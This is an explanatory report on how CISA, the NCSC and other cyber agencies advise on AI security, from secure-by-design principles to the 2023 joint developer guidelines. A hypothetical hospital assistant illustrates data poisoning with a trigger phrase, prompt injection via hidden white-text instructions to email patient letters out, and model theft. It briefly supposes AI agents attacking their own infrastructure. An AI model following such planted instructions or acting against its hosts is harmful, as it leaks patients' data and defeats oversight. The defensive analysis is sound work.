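# Government Cybersecurity Agencies and AI: How CISA and Its Counterparts Advise, Direct and Test

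## What national cyber agencies can do, and what securing an AI system means

National cybersecurity agencies defend their governments' computer networks and advise everyone else on defending theirs. Since about 2020 they have also tried to influence how companies build artificial intelligence, mostly by publishing advice, because few of them can order a software company to do anything. How far that advice reaches depends on whom the law allows an agency to command and what happens to those who ignore a command.

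### The agencies

The American agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), dates from 16 November 2018, when a new law turned a directorate of the Department of Homeland Security into an agency with its own name and director. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) opened in 2016 as part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) also sits inside an intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate. Germany and France keep their cyber agencies outside their intelligence services. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) answers to the interior ministry, and France's ANSSI answers to the prime minister's office. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, supports the member states' agencies and drafts common schemes for them, but it does not command them.

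Other bodies that are not civilian cyber agencies also work on AI security. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American signals intelligence agency and also protects military and intelligence systems. CAISI is a centre for AI testing and standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tests the most capable models for the government. Neither testing body defends networks or responds to incidents such as a ransomware attack on a hospital. CAISI recently became CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its name, because the US executive branch replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in its documents on 29 September 2026. The new term covers the same systems.

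### Five kinds of power

What these agencies do falls under five headings. No agency holds all five in full strength.

| Power | What the agency does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Publishes guidance that readers are free to ignore | The ACSC publishes the Essential Eight, a list of basic defences such as prompt patching and regular backups |
| Ordering government bodies | Sets ministries and agencies a task and a deadline | In December 2024 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to secure their cloud accounts by June 2025 |
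| Coordinating the repair of flaws | Brings together the finder of a flaw, the maker of the product and its users | When a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component, became public in December 2021, CISA kept a public list of affected products |
| Responding to incidents | Helps a victim contain an attack and recover | The NCSC coordinated the technical response when the WannaCry ransomware locked computers across the National Health Service in May 2017 |
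| Certifying or enforcing | Tests products against a standard, or penalises those who break a rule | The BSI certifies smart cards and other products under the Common Criteria, an international standard for security testing |

Companies do not have to certify their products unless a law or a large customer requires it. European governments have gone further in requiring certification than the United States, where CISA has no general power to certify software or to fine the companies that write it.

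### What CISA can order, and whom

CISA's strongest instrument is the binding operational directive. Title 44 of the U.S. Code (2024) defines it as "a compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal information from a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. The power formally belongs to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but CISA's founding law, the U.S. Congress' *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018* (2018), makes CISA's director responsible for carrying it out. Directives must follow the policies of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), whose director may revise or repeal any that do not.

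The law's scope depends on the word "agency", which in title 44 means executive departments, government corporations and independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. It does not include states, courts or private companies. Within the executive branch, the statute exempts national security systems and the sensitive systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. That leaves the civilian executive branch, which has 102 agencies by one recent official count.

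The statute provides a second tool for urgent cases, the emergency directive. If a threat to an agency's security is substantial, the Secretary may tell the agency's head to take "any lawful action" with the affected system, including one that a contractor runs on the agency's behalf, such as an AI product in a vendor's cloud. The order must use the least intrusive means and last for the shortest practicable time. CISA issued its first emergency directive in January 2019, after attackers had tampered with the records that direct internet traffic to government sites. Since 2021 the department has also had the authority to hunt for intruders inside federal networks without the host agency's permission.

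Federal civilian agencies must obey these directives, but many have missed their deadlines. Directive 25-01, the December 2024 order in the table, required agencies to adopt a set of secure settings for cloud services. The department's inspector general found that 88 of 102 agencies had not put all the mandatory settings in place by the deadline (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*). By February 2026, 78 still had not. These counts treat an agency that missed one setting the same as one that ignored the whole list, so they give little idea of how exposed the typical agency was. But the gaps included basic protections such as multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login).

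The inspector general attributed this to the law, writing in the audit that CISA "lacks the authority necessary to require full and timely implementation" of its directives. Lack of help was probably not the main cause, since CISA held more than 80 outreach sessions for about 1,000 participants and gave 17 organisations hands-on support before the deadlines, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements*. It is harder to know whether a penalty would have changed the result, because an agency short of engineers can miss a deadline even under threat of one.

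The audit's finding is consistent with the statute that makes directives compulsory, because agencies have a legal duty to comply but CISA has no sanction to use against one that fails. OMB has the nearest thing to a sanction. Title 44 makes its director responsible for overseeing compliance and refers to a separate accountability provision that extends to agencies' budgets. After each deadline, CISA sent OMB a record of which agencies had complied, and it sent alerts to those that had not.

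Under these powers, CISA's oversight consists of writing a requirement, checking who has met it, and reporting the result to an office that controls money. In arguments about AI policy, "oversight" often suggests a regulator that can demand documents, inspect premises and stop a product from going on sale. CISA comes close to that only inside the federal government's own networks. With a few narrow exceptions, it sees only what a private company chooses to show it.

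### What CISA can ask of companies

In CISA's founding law, the U.S. Congress gave the agency little power to compel the private sector. The director is to "coordinate" with non-federal entities and, "upon request", to provide analysis and technical help to the owners of critical infrastructure, meaning services such as power, water, hospitals and banks whose failure would harm the whole country. The Secretary of Homeland Security is to "recommend" protective measures. The list of duties includes one programme with regulatory force, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, but it applied to chemical plants, and Congress let it lapse in 2023.

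A section of title 6 of the U.S. Code, *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*, gives the details, and almost everything in it is voluntary. Companies may enter an agreement to share information about threats, but the section cannot be read to require them to. Response teams come when a victim asks for them. The section does not require makers to fix flaws, but the department "may" develop procedures for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately to the maker and publishing it once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed.

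The section contains one power to compel, a subpoena that Congress added in 2021. If CISA scans the internet and finds, for example, an industrial controller with a known flaw but cannot tell whose it is, the director may require an internet provider to hand over the subscriber's name, address and similar details. Each subpoena can cover at most 20 devices and cannot be used for home computers or phones. CISA must notify the owner of the flaw within seven days of identifying them, but it cannot make them repair it. CISA issued 47 of these subpoenas in 2021.

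The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will create a much broader duty by requiring companies to tell CISA when attackers get in. Under the rule CISA proposed in April 2024, a covered company would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 entities in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. If a company doesn't report, the act lets CISA request the information, then subpoena it, and finally refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can go to court.

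None of this binds anyone yet. CISA missed its September 2026 target for the final rule and sent the text to the White House budget office on 1 October. The text was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). In the meantime, CISA had added detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to its existing reporting form. *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, an article by lawyers in National Law Review, predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

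Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, and the rule will mostly exempt only small businesses, so a large AI developer would probably have to report a breach of its own systems. Such reports would give the government new and useful information. But the rule only requires developers to report harm after it happens, and they would remain free to decide how securely to build their next model.

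### Three things people call AI security

Officials and companies use "AI security" to mean three different things. The first is protecting AI systems from people who want to corrupt, hijack or steal them. The second is defending ordinary computers against attackers who use AI, for instance to find flaws faster or to write convincing fraudulent emails in bulk. The third is using AI for defence, such as having a model search a program for flaws so that its owner can fix them before anyone exploits them.

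CISA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the agency's plan to promote AI as a tool of cyber defence, protect AI systems from cyber threats, and deter people from using AI against critical infrastructure. These three aims depend on different people. Only developers can build models that resist tampering, and CISA can only try to persuade them. It mainly argues that they should follow "secure by design", the principle that a product's maker, not the customer, carries the burden of security. Much of the work of defending against attackers who use AI falls to whoever runs the software under attack. Where that is a federal agency, CISA can give orders. Directive 26-04, of June 2026, set agencies deadlines for fixing flaws according to risk. Using AI for defence depends partly on the government's own tools, and CISA has run a pilot that used AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in critical government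 software.

The testing bodies mainly work on a different part of the problem from most of the agencies' guidance. When the AI Security Institute tests whether a model can break into a simulated company network, it learns about what an attacker could do with the model, but much less about whether someone could steal or trick the model.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research, followed by a workshop, to rank what the field should do next. It lists agreement on terminology among the field's needs. It ranks a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important, followed by better sharing of information about incidents. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and they disclose that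 some of the recommendations could expand its market. RAND, the research institute that employs some of the other authors, therefore put the paper through independent review. The ranking is best read as informed opinion from people close to the work.

Gekker and colleagues also discuss hijacked AI agents, which do not fit neatly into the threefold division. An AI agent is a system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or running code, with limited supervision. An attacker who hijacks one has both compromised an AI system and gained an AI attacker. The paper then considers agents that attack the infrastructure they run on with no outside attacker involved. In that case, securing the system and controlling its behaviour become the same task.

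### A hospital assistant and four ways to attack it

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a hospital buys an AI assistant that reads letters from patients. It summarises each letter, marks it urgent or routine, files it in the patient's record and drafts a reply. The vendor took a general language model and trained it further on several years of old letters and the decisions nurses had made about them. The assistant runs on a server with access to the records and the hospital's email.

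**Data poisoning** happens while the model is learning. For example, the vendor might retrain the assistant every month on recent letters. An attacker sends in many harmless letters that all contain the same odd phrase, and the nurses correctly mark them as routine. The model learns to treat the phrase as a sign of a routine letter. Months later, a letter describing chest pain contains the phrase, and the assistant puts it at the bottom of the pile. The vendor's tests would probably miss this, because none of the test letters includes the phrase. There is no faulty code to correct, so the vendor has to find the bad examples, remove them and train the model again. It can do that only if it kept a record of where its data came from.

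**Prompt injection** happens while the finished assistant is in use. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is to work on as one sequence of text, and it has no dependable way to tell them apart. An attacker can therefore send a letter with an extra paragraph, perhaps in white type on a white page, instructing the assistant to email the last ten letters to an outside address. If the assistant follows the paragraph, it sends out patients' private letters without the attacker having to break a password.

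Training a model to disregard such instructions helps, but some will still get through, so it is more reliable for the vendor to limit the damage they can do. It can remove the assistant's ability to send email, or require a member of staff to approve each message. Each restriction also reduces the labour the assistant saves, which is why the hospital bought it.

**Theft of the model**, in its simplest form, means copying the file that holds its weights, the very large set of numbers that store what it has learned. Whoever copies the weights has the product without paying to train it. A slower method is to send the assistant a great many letters and train an imitation on its answers. The vendor loses its investment, and the hospital may lose control of patient information, since models can reproduce passages of their training data and this one was trained on patients' letters. A thief can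 also test poisoned phrases and hidden instructions on the stolen copy in private until one works, then use it on the real system. Two of the ten most important priorities in the ranking by Gekker and colleagues concern this threat: running models inside protected hardware, and building a tamper-resistant module to hold the weights.

**Flaws in the surrounding software** are outside the model. The assistant needs a web page where patients upload letters, a program that opens the attachments, a database and a login for staff. A bug in the program that opens attachments can let someone run commands on the server by sending a malformed file, before the model processes any text. CISA's view is that "fundamental security practices still apply", whatever else is different about AI.

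The agencies' existing procedures suit these software flaws best. A bug in a document reader can have an entry in a public list, a patch, and a deadline for federal agencies to install it. There is no equivalent patch for a model that follows hidden instructions. Its maker can reduce how often the attack succeeds, but attackers can still try different wordings.

CISA's powers also depend on who owns the hospital. The Department of Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and is a federal agency, so CISA could order it to patch the assistant or, in an emergency, disconnect it, even if the vendor hosts the system. CISA would warn a private hospital and help if asked, and probably from 2027 the hospital would have to report an incident within 72 hours. CISA could not order the vendor to change the product in either case, though a vendor that wanted to keep Veterans Affairs as a customer would have a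 strong reason to change it.

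## 2020 to 2023: the first AI security advice and the idea of secure by design

European agencies published advice on AI security before CISA did, and before most people had used a chatbot. Their advice mostly concerned systems that classified images or processed text, and none of it was binding.

### Early advice in Europe

ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) is essentially an inventory. With help from specialists in companies, universities and national agencies, ENISA divided the life of an AI system into 12 phases, from setting a business goal to judging whether the system had met it. It listed everything that needs protection in those phases and identified 74 threats. The threats include accidents as well as attacks, since an employee who corrupts a training set by mistake can do as much damage as a saboteur. ENISA wrote much less about countermeasures. It concluded that someone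 still had to develop a "toolbox" of concrete ones, and that each sector would need to assess its own risks.

Buyers could make more direct use of the BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021), a set of criteria for independent audits of AI services that run in the cloud. It adds requirements on robustness, data quality, explainability and similar matters to C5, the BSI's general catalogue for cloud services. For example, one criterion requires the provider to include AI-specific attacks in its risk management. The hospital that bought the letter-reading assistant could ask its vendor for an audit report every year and use it to decide whether the product was safe enough.

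That decision would be the hospital's alone. The BSI explains on its question-and-answer page, *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, that use of the criteria is voluntary, that no certificate exists, and that it neither chooses the auditors nor sees their reports. Customers have to analyse the reports themselves and bear any remaining risk. The BSI also considers it an open question how far anyone can audit a model's robustness. An auditor can confirm that a provider has analysed how its model might fail under attack, which is much weaker than confirming that the model withstands one. The BSI has decided not to update the catalogue while international standards are still changing.

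For *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), Britain's NCSC looked for ways to attack a generic machine learning project at each stage, up to the disposal of the finished system. The agency chose not to write a checklist. Kate S, its data science research lead, gave part of the reason in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*. Security testing depends on understanding how a component works, but a model derives its logic from data, and often nobody can fully explain its behaviour. Testers may also have billions of possible inputs to check, and each retraining produces a new version that someone has to assess again, sometimes several times a day.

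A machine learning specialist told Tech Monitor that the principles were a positive step but "vague" on detail. That seems fair for much of the document, but one piece of advice was specific enough to act on. The NCSC told designers to work out what would happen if the model failed, and to limit the damage by putting ordinary rule-based software around it. It acknowledged that such limits can make the model less useful.

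### Who should carry the burden

CISA focused on who should do the work of making a product secure, which the BSI had largely left to the customer. On 13 April 2023 it published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. The agencies objected that manufacturers were selling flawed products and leaving customers to install the fixes at their own expense. They set out three principles for preventing the flaws instead.

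Under the principle of ownership, manufacturers take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes. They deliver products that are already secure, with the important protections switched on at no extra charge. The agencies compared these protections to the seat belts in every new car. The hospital's vendor, for instance, would deliver the assistant unable to email outside addresses until someone chose to allow it, and would not charge extra for activity logs.

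The agencies used "transparency" mostly to mean openness about flaws and protections. They advised manufacturers to publish complete records of the vulnerabilities in their products, including root causes, and to share what they learn from customers, such as how many use strong authentication. They warned against treating a long list of published flaws as a sign of bad software, because a company that tests thoroughly also finds more flaws. In 2022 the NCSC had advised developers to be careful about publishing details of a model's architecture and training data, since an attacker can use them to build a similar model and practise on it. A company can usually follow both pieces of advice by disclosing its flaws without publishing its designs. They conflict when a developer must decide whether to describe a successful attack that it does not know how to prevent.

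The third principle is leadership from the top, because executives decide whether a product ships with the problems engineers find. The agencies suggested regular meetings about security with senior management, a named person or team in charge of it, and promotion criteria that reward secure products. They accepted that all this might raise development costs but argued that manufacturers would save on patching later.

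The document also recommends engineering practices such as using programming languages that prevent common memory errors and providing a "software bill of materials" that names every component in a product. Another is a safe way of sending commands to databases, which became important in the later argument about AI. On 16 October 2023 CISA (2023) and a larger group of partners, among them Japan, South Korea, Israel and Singapore, published an update that explicitly included makers of AI systems and models.

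### Is AI like other software?

CISA had already made the case for including them. On 18 August 2023 two of its officials, Lai and Spring, in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, complained that discussions of AI "often swirl with mysticism". Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. AI is a type of software. It processes data and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions.
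2. Whoever makes software should build security into it from the start and keep it secure until the product is retired.
3. The practices that secure other software also work for AI, and AI engineers have too often skipped them.
4. Weaknesses peculiar to AI matter mainly once everything else is secure, because an attacker who can break into the surrounding system has no need to fool the model.

They concluded that AI developers should start with the existing practices and add to them where AI differs. The argument also suited CISA because it had little power over companies and could bring AI into a programme it already had.

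The claim about responsibility rests on the maker being better placed than the customer to prevent harm, so it does not depend on AI being software. The maker's advantage is even greater with AI, since a hospital cannot retrain a language model. But an AI product often has more than one maker. One company trains the general model, and another connects it to patient records and email. Lai and Spring wrote of "manufacturers" without dividing the work between these companies, so each could reasonably expect the other to deal with a given weakness.

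There is good evidence that ordinary security practices carry over to AI. Twelve days after the CISA post, the NCSC published *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, in which Martin R described several recent failures. Developers commonly downloaded models as Pickle files, which can run any code they contain when opened. MLflow, a tool for managing machine learning projects, had a flaw that let remote attackers read any file on its server. In December 2022 someone uploaded malicious code to a public software library under the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch, a popular framework for building models, and many users installed it by mistake. A safer file format, timely updates and checks on where software comes from would have prevented much of this, and none of these remedies is specific to AI.

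Martin R's other example, MathGPT, is harder to classify. It turned plain-English questions into code for doing mathematics, then ran the code. A security researcher realised this and wrote an input that gave access to the host computer, where the researcher could extract a secret key. The attack went through the model, but the damage depended on the familiar design error of running untrusted code where it could reach something valuable.

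The fourth step is the weakest. Lai and Spring illustrated it with altered images that cause a car or a security camera to misread a scene, and noted that an attacker who controls the underlying computer can change the result anyway. But someone who wants the hospital's letters and can't get into its servers can still send it a letter containing hidden instructions. The more text from strangers a system reads, and the more tools it can use, the less sense it makes to leave the model's own weaknesses until last. Lai and Spring did not discuss this kind of attack, called prompt injection, although researchers had named it in 2022.

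AI models differ most clearly from other software when they need repair. A trained model, such as the poisoned hospital assistant, has no faulty lines of code to rewrite, and further training may also change behaviour that did not need correcting.

David C, an NCSC technical director, made this point in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which compares two attacks that look alike. David C was worried that security staff were treating prompt injection as a new version of a problem they already knew how to solve. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. SQL injection works when a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a search box straight into such a command. An attacker types characters that end the search and begin a new command, perhaps one that copies the whole database.

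"Parameterised queries" completely prevent this and are among the practices CISA and its partners recommended in April 2023. The website sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database has already fixed what the command does, so it treats the text only as something to search for, whatever the text contains.

A language model has no equivalent of the gap, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, including both the instructions and the letter. Developers can train it to give priority to their instructions, mark the letter as data, or scan for suspicious phrases. These measures make attacks harder, but the model still does not enforce a distinction between instructions and data. David C therefore thought there was "a good chance" that nobody would ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

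This argument rests on how current models work and is not a proof. It would no longer hold if someone built a useful model that kept instructions and data apart. For models that don't keep them apart, David C recommended designing on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes succeed. One rule is that a model handling someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. While the hospital assistant reads a patient's letter, it could file the letter but could not open other patients' records or send email. A separate program, with no language model in it, would enforce the limit. If the remaining risk is still too great, the NCSC advises that a language model may be the wrong tool.

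The agencies' view of who is responsible applies to prompt injection better than their hope of removing whole classes of flaw at the source. A secure design for prompt injection limits what a manipulated model can do, much as the NCSC had advised in 2022. This is more to ask of companies than using parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection with almost no loss of website features.

### CISA's roadmap and Executive Order 14110

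CISA (2023) set out its plans in the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 November 2023. Two weeks earlier, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe and secure development of AI. The roadmap combined the executive order's tasks with work CISA had chosen itself. It had five "lines of effort", each with a provisional measure of success.

| Line of effort | Examples of planned work | Proposed measure |
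|---|---|---|
| Use AI in CISA's own work | Keep an inventory of uses; test AI that looks for flaws in government software | More responsible uses of AI tools at CISA |
| Assure AI systems | Write guidance on buying, building and running AI; take an AI flaw through coordinated vulnerability disclosure as a trial | Greater adherence to CISA's guidance |
| Protect critical infrastructure from malicious uses of AI | Set up JCDC.AI, a group for working with companies on AI threats | Number of publications and engagements |
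| Work with other agencies, other countries and the public | Publish joint guidance | Share of AI guidance written with partners |
| Expand AI expertise | Recruit and train staff | More AI expertise in the workforce |

Only the second measure concerns what people outside CISA do, and the roadmap gives no method for calculating it. CISA admitted that it was hard to find measures of its effectiveness rather than its activity, and promised more specific ones in its annual plans. CISA could meet the targets for publications and partnerships even if no AI product became safer.

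Some of the planned work followed. Joint guidelines for AI developers came out within two weeks, and on 13 June 2024 CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on responding to AI security incidents.

Executive Order 14110 gave its main infrastructure tasks to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and CISA did much of the work. The agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector had to assess the risks of using AI there, and CISA considered risks that crossed sectors. They delivered the first assessments in January 2024 and were to repeat them at least once a year. The department had 180 days to write safety and security guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, and published them in April 2024. The order also required the pilot in which CISA used AI to find flaws in government software. Developers had to report on their most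 powerful models to the Commerce Department rather than Homeland Security.

The order also required White House officials, within 240 days of the guidelines, to coordinate steps by the agencies with authority over critical infrastructure to make all or part of the guidelines mandatory. That period ended in late December 2024, and no general mandate had appeared when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

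The revocation removed the instruction to pursue a mandate and the duty to repeat the sector assessments. That week the department also dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including the AI Safety and Security Board, which the order had created. The guidelines and the pilot results already existed, and secure by design had never depended on the order. CISA has since marked the roadmap, which covered only 2023 and 2024, as archived. The mandate would have applied to the power companies, hospitals and banks that use AI, not to the developers whom CISA wanted to carry the burden of security.

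## 2023 to 2025: the joint guidelines for AI developers, stage by stage

The NCSC published the agencies' advice to AI developers, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, on 27 November 2023. It led the work, with CISA as its main partner. The guidelines divide the life of an AI system into design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance, and describe what a careful organisation does at each stage.

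### How the guidelines came about

In June 2023 Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, warned in a speech about the dangers of adding security to AI systems years after companies had built them. According to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, the agency intended the guidelines to address that problem. Shortly before the guidelines came out, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, where governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most advanced models. Claire W, in *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, recalled that the summit stressed a secure by design approach, which became the guidelines' main principle.

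Twenty-three agencies from 18 countries signed the guidelines. They came from every G7 country and from others including Chile, Nigeria, Israel and Singapore. Most were cyber agencies like CISA, but South Korea signed through its intelligence service and Poland partly through its digital ministry. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign.

Seventeen outside organisations contributed, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the research institute RAND. Meta and Amazon are not listed. The companies' help probably kept the advice practical. It also let some of the firms that the agencies most wanted to influence help shape the advice they were given.

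Alejandro Mayorkas, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, called the guidelines a "historic agreement" that developers must invest in protecting their customers. The agreement was between governments, none of which committed to imposing requirements on developers. CISA (2023) said the guidelines complemented the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House earlier that year.

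### Who should act on them

The agencies wrote the guidelines for "providers", meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The agencies mainly had in mind companies that build products on an existing model, often one that another firm runs and makes available over the internet. The hospital's vendor, which adapted a general language model to read patients' letters, is a typical case. The guidelines apply to all machine learning, but not to systems that follow hand-written rules.

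The joint guidelines also divide the work between the company that trains a model and the company that builds on it, which Lai and Spring had not done. The vendor is both a user of the general model and the provider of the assistant. The agencies say that whoever supplies a component should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the chain, because those people usually can't see inside the component or judge its risks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023), considered this consistent with the US government's cybersecurity strategy.

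Suppliers should build in protections where they can and make the safest setting the default. If they cannot remove a risk, they should tell the next company in the chain what risk it is accepting and how to use the component safely. For prompt injection, the model company would train its model to resist hidden instructions and warn the vendor that some will still work. The vendor would then limit what the assistant can do and tell the hospital what risk remains.

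This works if each company does all it can to reduce the risk before passing the rest on, but the agencies named nobody to judge whether it has. A company could write a thorough warning, do little else, and leave most of the risk with the hospital, which knows least about the model.

### Design

The team should first be confident that AI is right for the job. The vendor might decide that a language model suits summaries and draft replies, while a much smaller model could mark letters urgent or routine. The agencies note that simpler models can be easier to interpret than large ones. A small sorting model is also less useful to an attacker because it can only choose between two labels.

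The team then models the threats by listing who might attack the system, how they would do it, and how an attack would affect the hospital, its patients and the wider public. Sensitive data, such as the medical letters the assistant handles, makes a system a more attractive target. The first threat on the assistant's list would be that anyone can send it text by mailing a letter.

The risks also depend on where the model comes from. If the vendor downloads one, the file may contain harmful code, so the agencies advise scanning it and opening it in an isolated environment, as with any untrusted program. If the vendor uses a model that another company runs, patients' letters leave the vendor's control, so the agencies suggest safeguards such as requiring users to log in and to confirm before sending anything sensitive. In both cases, the vendor should look into the supplier's security.

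The most useful design measure for the assistant is limiting what it can do. The agencies advise restricting what an AI component can trigger, giving users and components no more access than they need, and making customers opt in to riskier features. The vendor could therefore limit the part that reads letters to writing a summary and a draft reply, and leave a member of staff to send the reply. A hospital that wanted automatic replies would have to switch them on after reading an explanation of the danger.

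By the end of this stage, the team has written down the threats, the reasons for its main choices, and the risks it has accepted. It has no product to test yet, but it can test the plan by drafting a hostile letter and tracing on the diagram which records, accounts and people the letter could reach.

### Development

Most AI products rely heavily on models, datasets and software libraries made by others. The agencies ask developers to hold the suppliers of these components to the standards they apply to any other software, and to have an alternative ready for critical systems in case a supplier fails to meet them. At the hospital, nurses might go back to sorting letters by hand.

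The agencies also want developers to know what assets they need to protect and where those assets are, including models, training data, user feedback, prompts, logs and test results. They ask developers to track versions of each and be able to return to a known good state. They want documentation of where training data came from, what the system is for, how it might fail, and when someone should review it. The records should include cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file that change if anyone alters it.

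These records would help the vendor recover if someone had poisoned the training letters with an odd phrase. Once the team knew the phrase, it could find the letters that contained it, see when the first one arrived, and go back to the last model trained before that date. Hospitals could keep using the older model while the team retrained the newer one.

Testing at this stage mostly covers what goes into the model. The team would scan the downloaded model file and check before each training run that the letters still match their recorded hashes. The hashes would not catch the poisoned letters, because nobody altered them after they arrived, so the team could also search for wording that turns up suspiciously often in letters marked routine.

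The last development measure concerns technical debt, the engineering shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. The agencies expect AI projects to have a lot of it because development is fast and the field has few settled protocols. The vendor might, for example, have given its training program full access to the live patient records because that was quicker than building a separate copy. The agencies don't forbid such shortcuts, but they want the team to record and manage them from the start.

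### Deployment

Before the assistant goes into service, the vendor should separate the systems that hold sensitive material, so that someone who breaks into the web page for uploading letters does not find the training data on the same machine. The agencies also ask for controls on the questions outsiders can put to a model, to make the model harder to copy. For the assistant, that could mean limiting how many letters one account can submit per hour.

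The vendor also needs a plan for incidents. It should keep offline backups of critical material, train the people who will respond, and give customers good activity logs at no extra charge. The hospital would need to know who can switch the assistant off at night and how urgent letters will then reach a nurse.

The agencies want developers to release a system only after "appropriate and effective" security evaluation, such as red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. For the assistant, testers might send 200 letters with instructions hidden in white type, in photographs or in other languages. If five of them distort a summary but none gets information out of the hospital, the vendor has to decide whether that is good enough, because the agencies set no pass mark. Either way, the vendor should tell the hospital about the five, since the agencies advise developers to be clear about known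 limitations.

Finally, the vendor should make the assistant easy to use safely, ideally by offering only the most secure setting. The vendor should also state which parts of security are the hospital's job, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave, and whether it will use patients' letters to retrain the model.

### Operation and maintenance

Once a system is released, the agencies ask providers to monitor how it behaves and what people send it. The vendor could track the share of letters the assistant marks urgent each week and investigate a sudden fall. This would miss the poisoned phrase, which affects only the few letters that contain it. A nurse who rereads a random sample of the letters marked routine would be more likely to catch it, though the chance would still be small if the phrase is rare.

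To investigate an attack, the vendor needs logs of what the assistant read. But those logs consist of patients' letters, so they are another store of private information that someone could steal. The agencies advise logging inputs within the limits of privacy law and protecting the logs as sensitive data, and they leave the provider to decide how much to keep and for how long.

The agencies recommend automatic updates by default, which makes sense for fixing a bug in the program that opens attachments. But a retrained model may sort a hospital's letters differently, and the hospital would want to check that first. The agencies therefore suggest treating major changes to data, models or prompts like new versions of the product and letting customers preview them.

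The agencies also ask providers to share what they learn, let security researchers look for flaws and report them, publish bulletins about vulnerabilities when necessary, and fix problems quickly. A bulletin about an attack on one hospital's AI assistant could spare another hospital the same attack.

### What it costs to skip the design stage

Suppose instead that the vendor had skipped the design stage and built a single program that reads letters, opens any patient's record and sends email. It does well in demonstrations, and a dozen hospitals buy it. Then a hostile letter makes it send out private correspondence. The engineers cannot patch the model against every such letter, so they have to divide the program into parts with different permissions, a change that would have taken an afternoon with a diagram at the design stage. Now they must also rewrite the program's connections to each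 hospital's records and repeat their tests, and staff used to automatic replies have to start approving each message.

Other omissions are worse because later work can't fully make up for them. If the vendor sent letters to an outside model company without agreeing how it could use them, the vendor can't be sure of getting them back. If nobody recorded where the training letters came from, the vendor may have to discard them all.

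The agencies accept that secure by design takes "significant resources" throughout a system's life but argue, without giving figures, that it prevents costly redesigns. The argument is convincing for permissions and data records, because so much later work depends on them, but less so for measures such as staff training, which a company can introduce later at roughly the same cost.

### Advice for organisations that run AI systems

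On 15 April 2024 the NSA and its partners expanded the guidance on the last two stages for organisations that run AI systems developed by others. The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) advises these organisations to require a threat model from the developer, so that they know which threats the developer considered. It also recommends making the same person accountable for AI security and the organisation's overall cybersecurity.

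Some of the measures are much more specific than those of 2023. Organisations should inspect an imported model in a secure development zone before using it anywhere else, and run a full evaluation each time they change to a new version. They should store the encryption keys for the model's weights in a hardware security module, a device built to resist tampering. Access to the weights should require two people. In a major incident, organisations should be able to cut every incoming connection to the model at once.

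NSA (2024) is intended for owners of national security systems and defence contractors, and describes its advice as most applicable to "high-threat, high-value environments". A hospital that ran the assistant on its own servers could use much of the advice, but might reasonably decide that requiring two people for access to the weights was excessive. If the vendor ran the assistant, the advice would apply to the vendor instead.

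### Advice on data

The next addition, the NSA's *AI Data Security* (22 May 2025), covers the data used to train and operate AI systems. It lists ten general practices, such as encrypting data, tracking its origin and deleting it securely, then examines three risks: the data supply chain, deliberate tampering, and drift.

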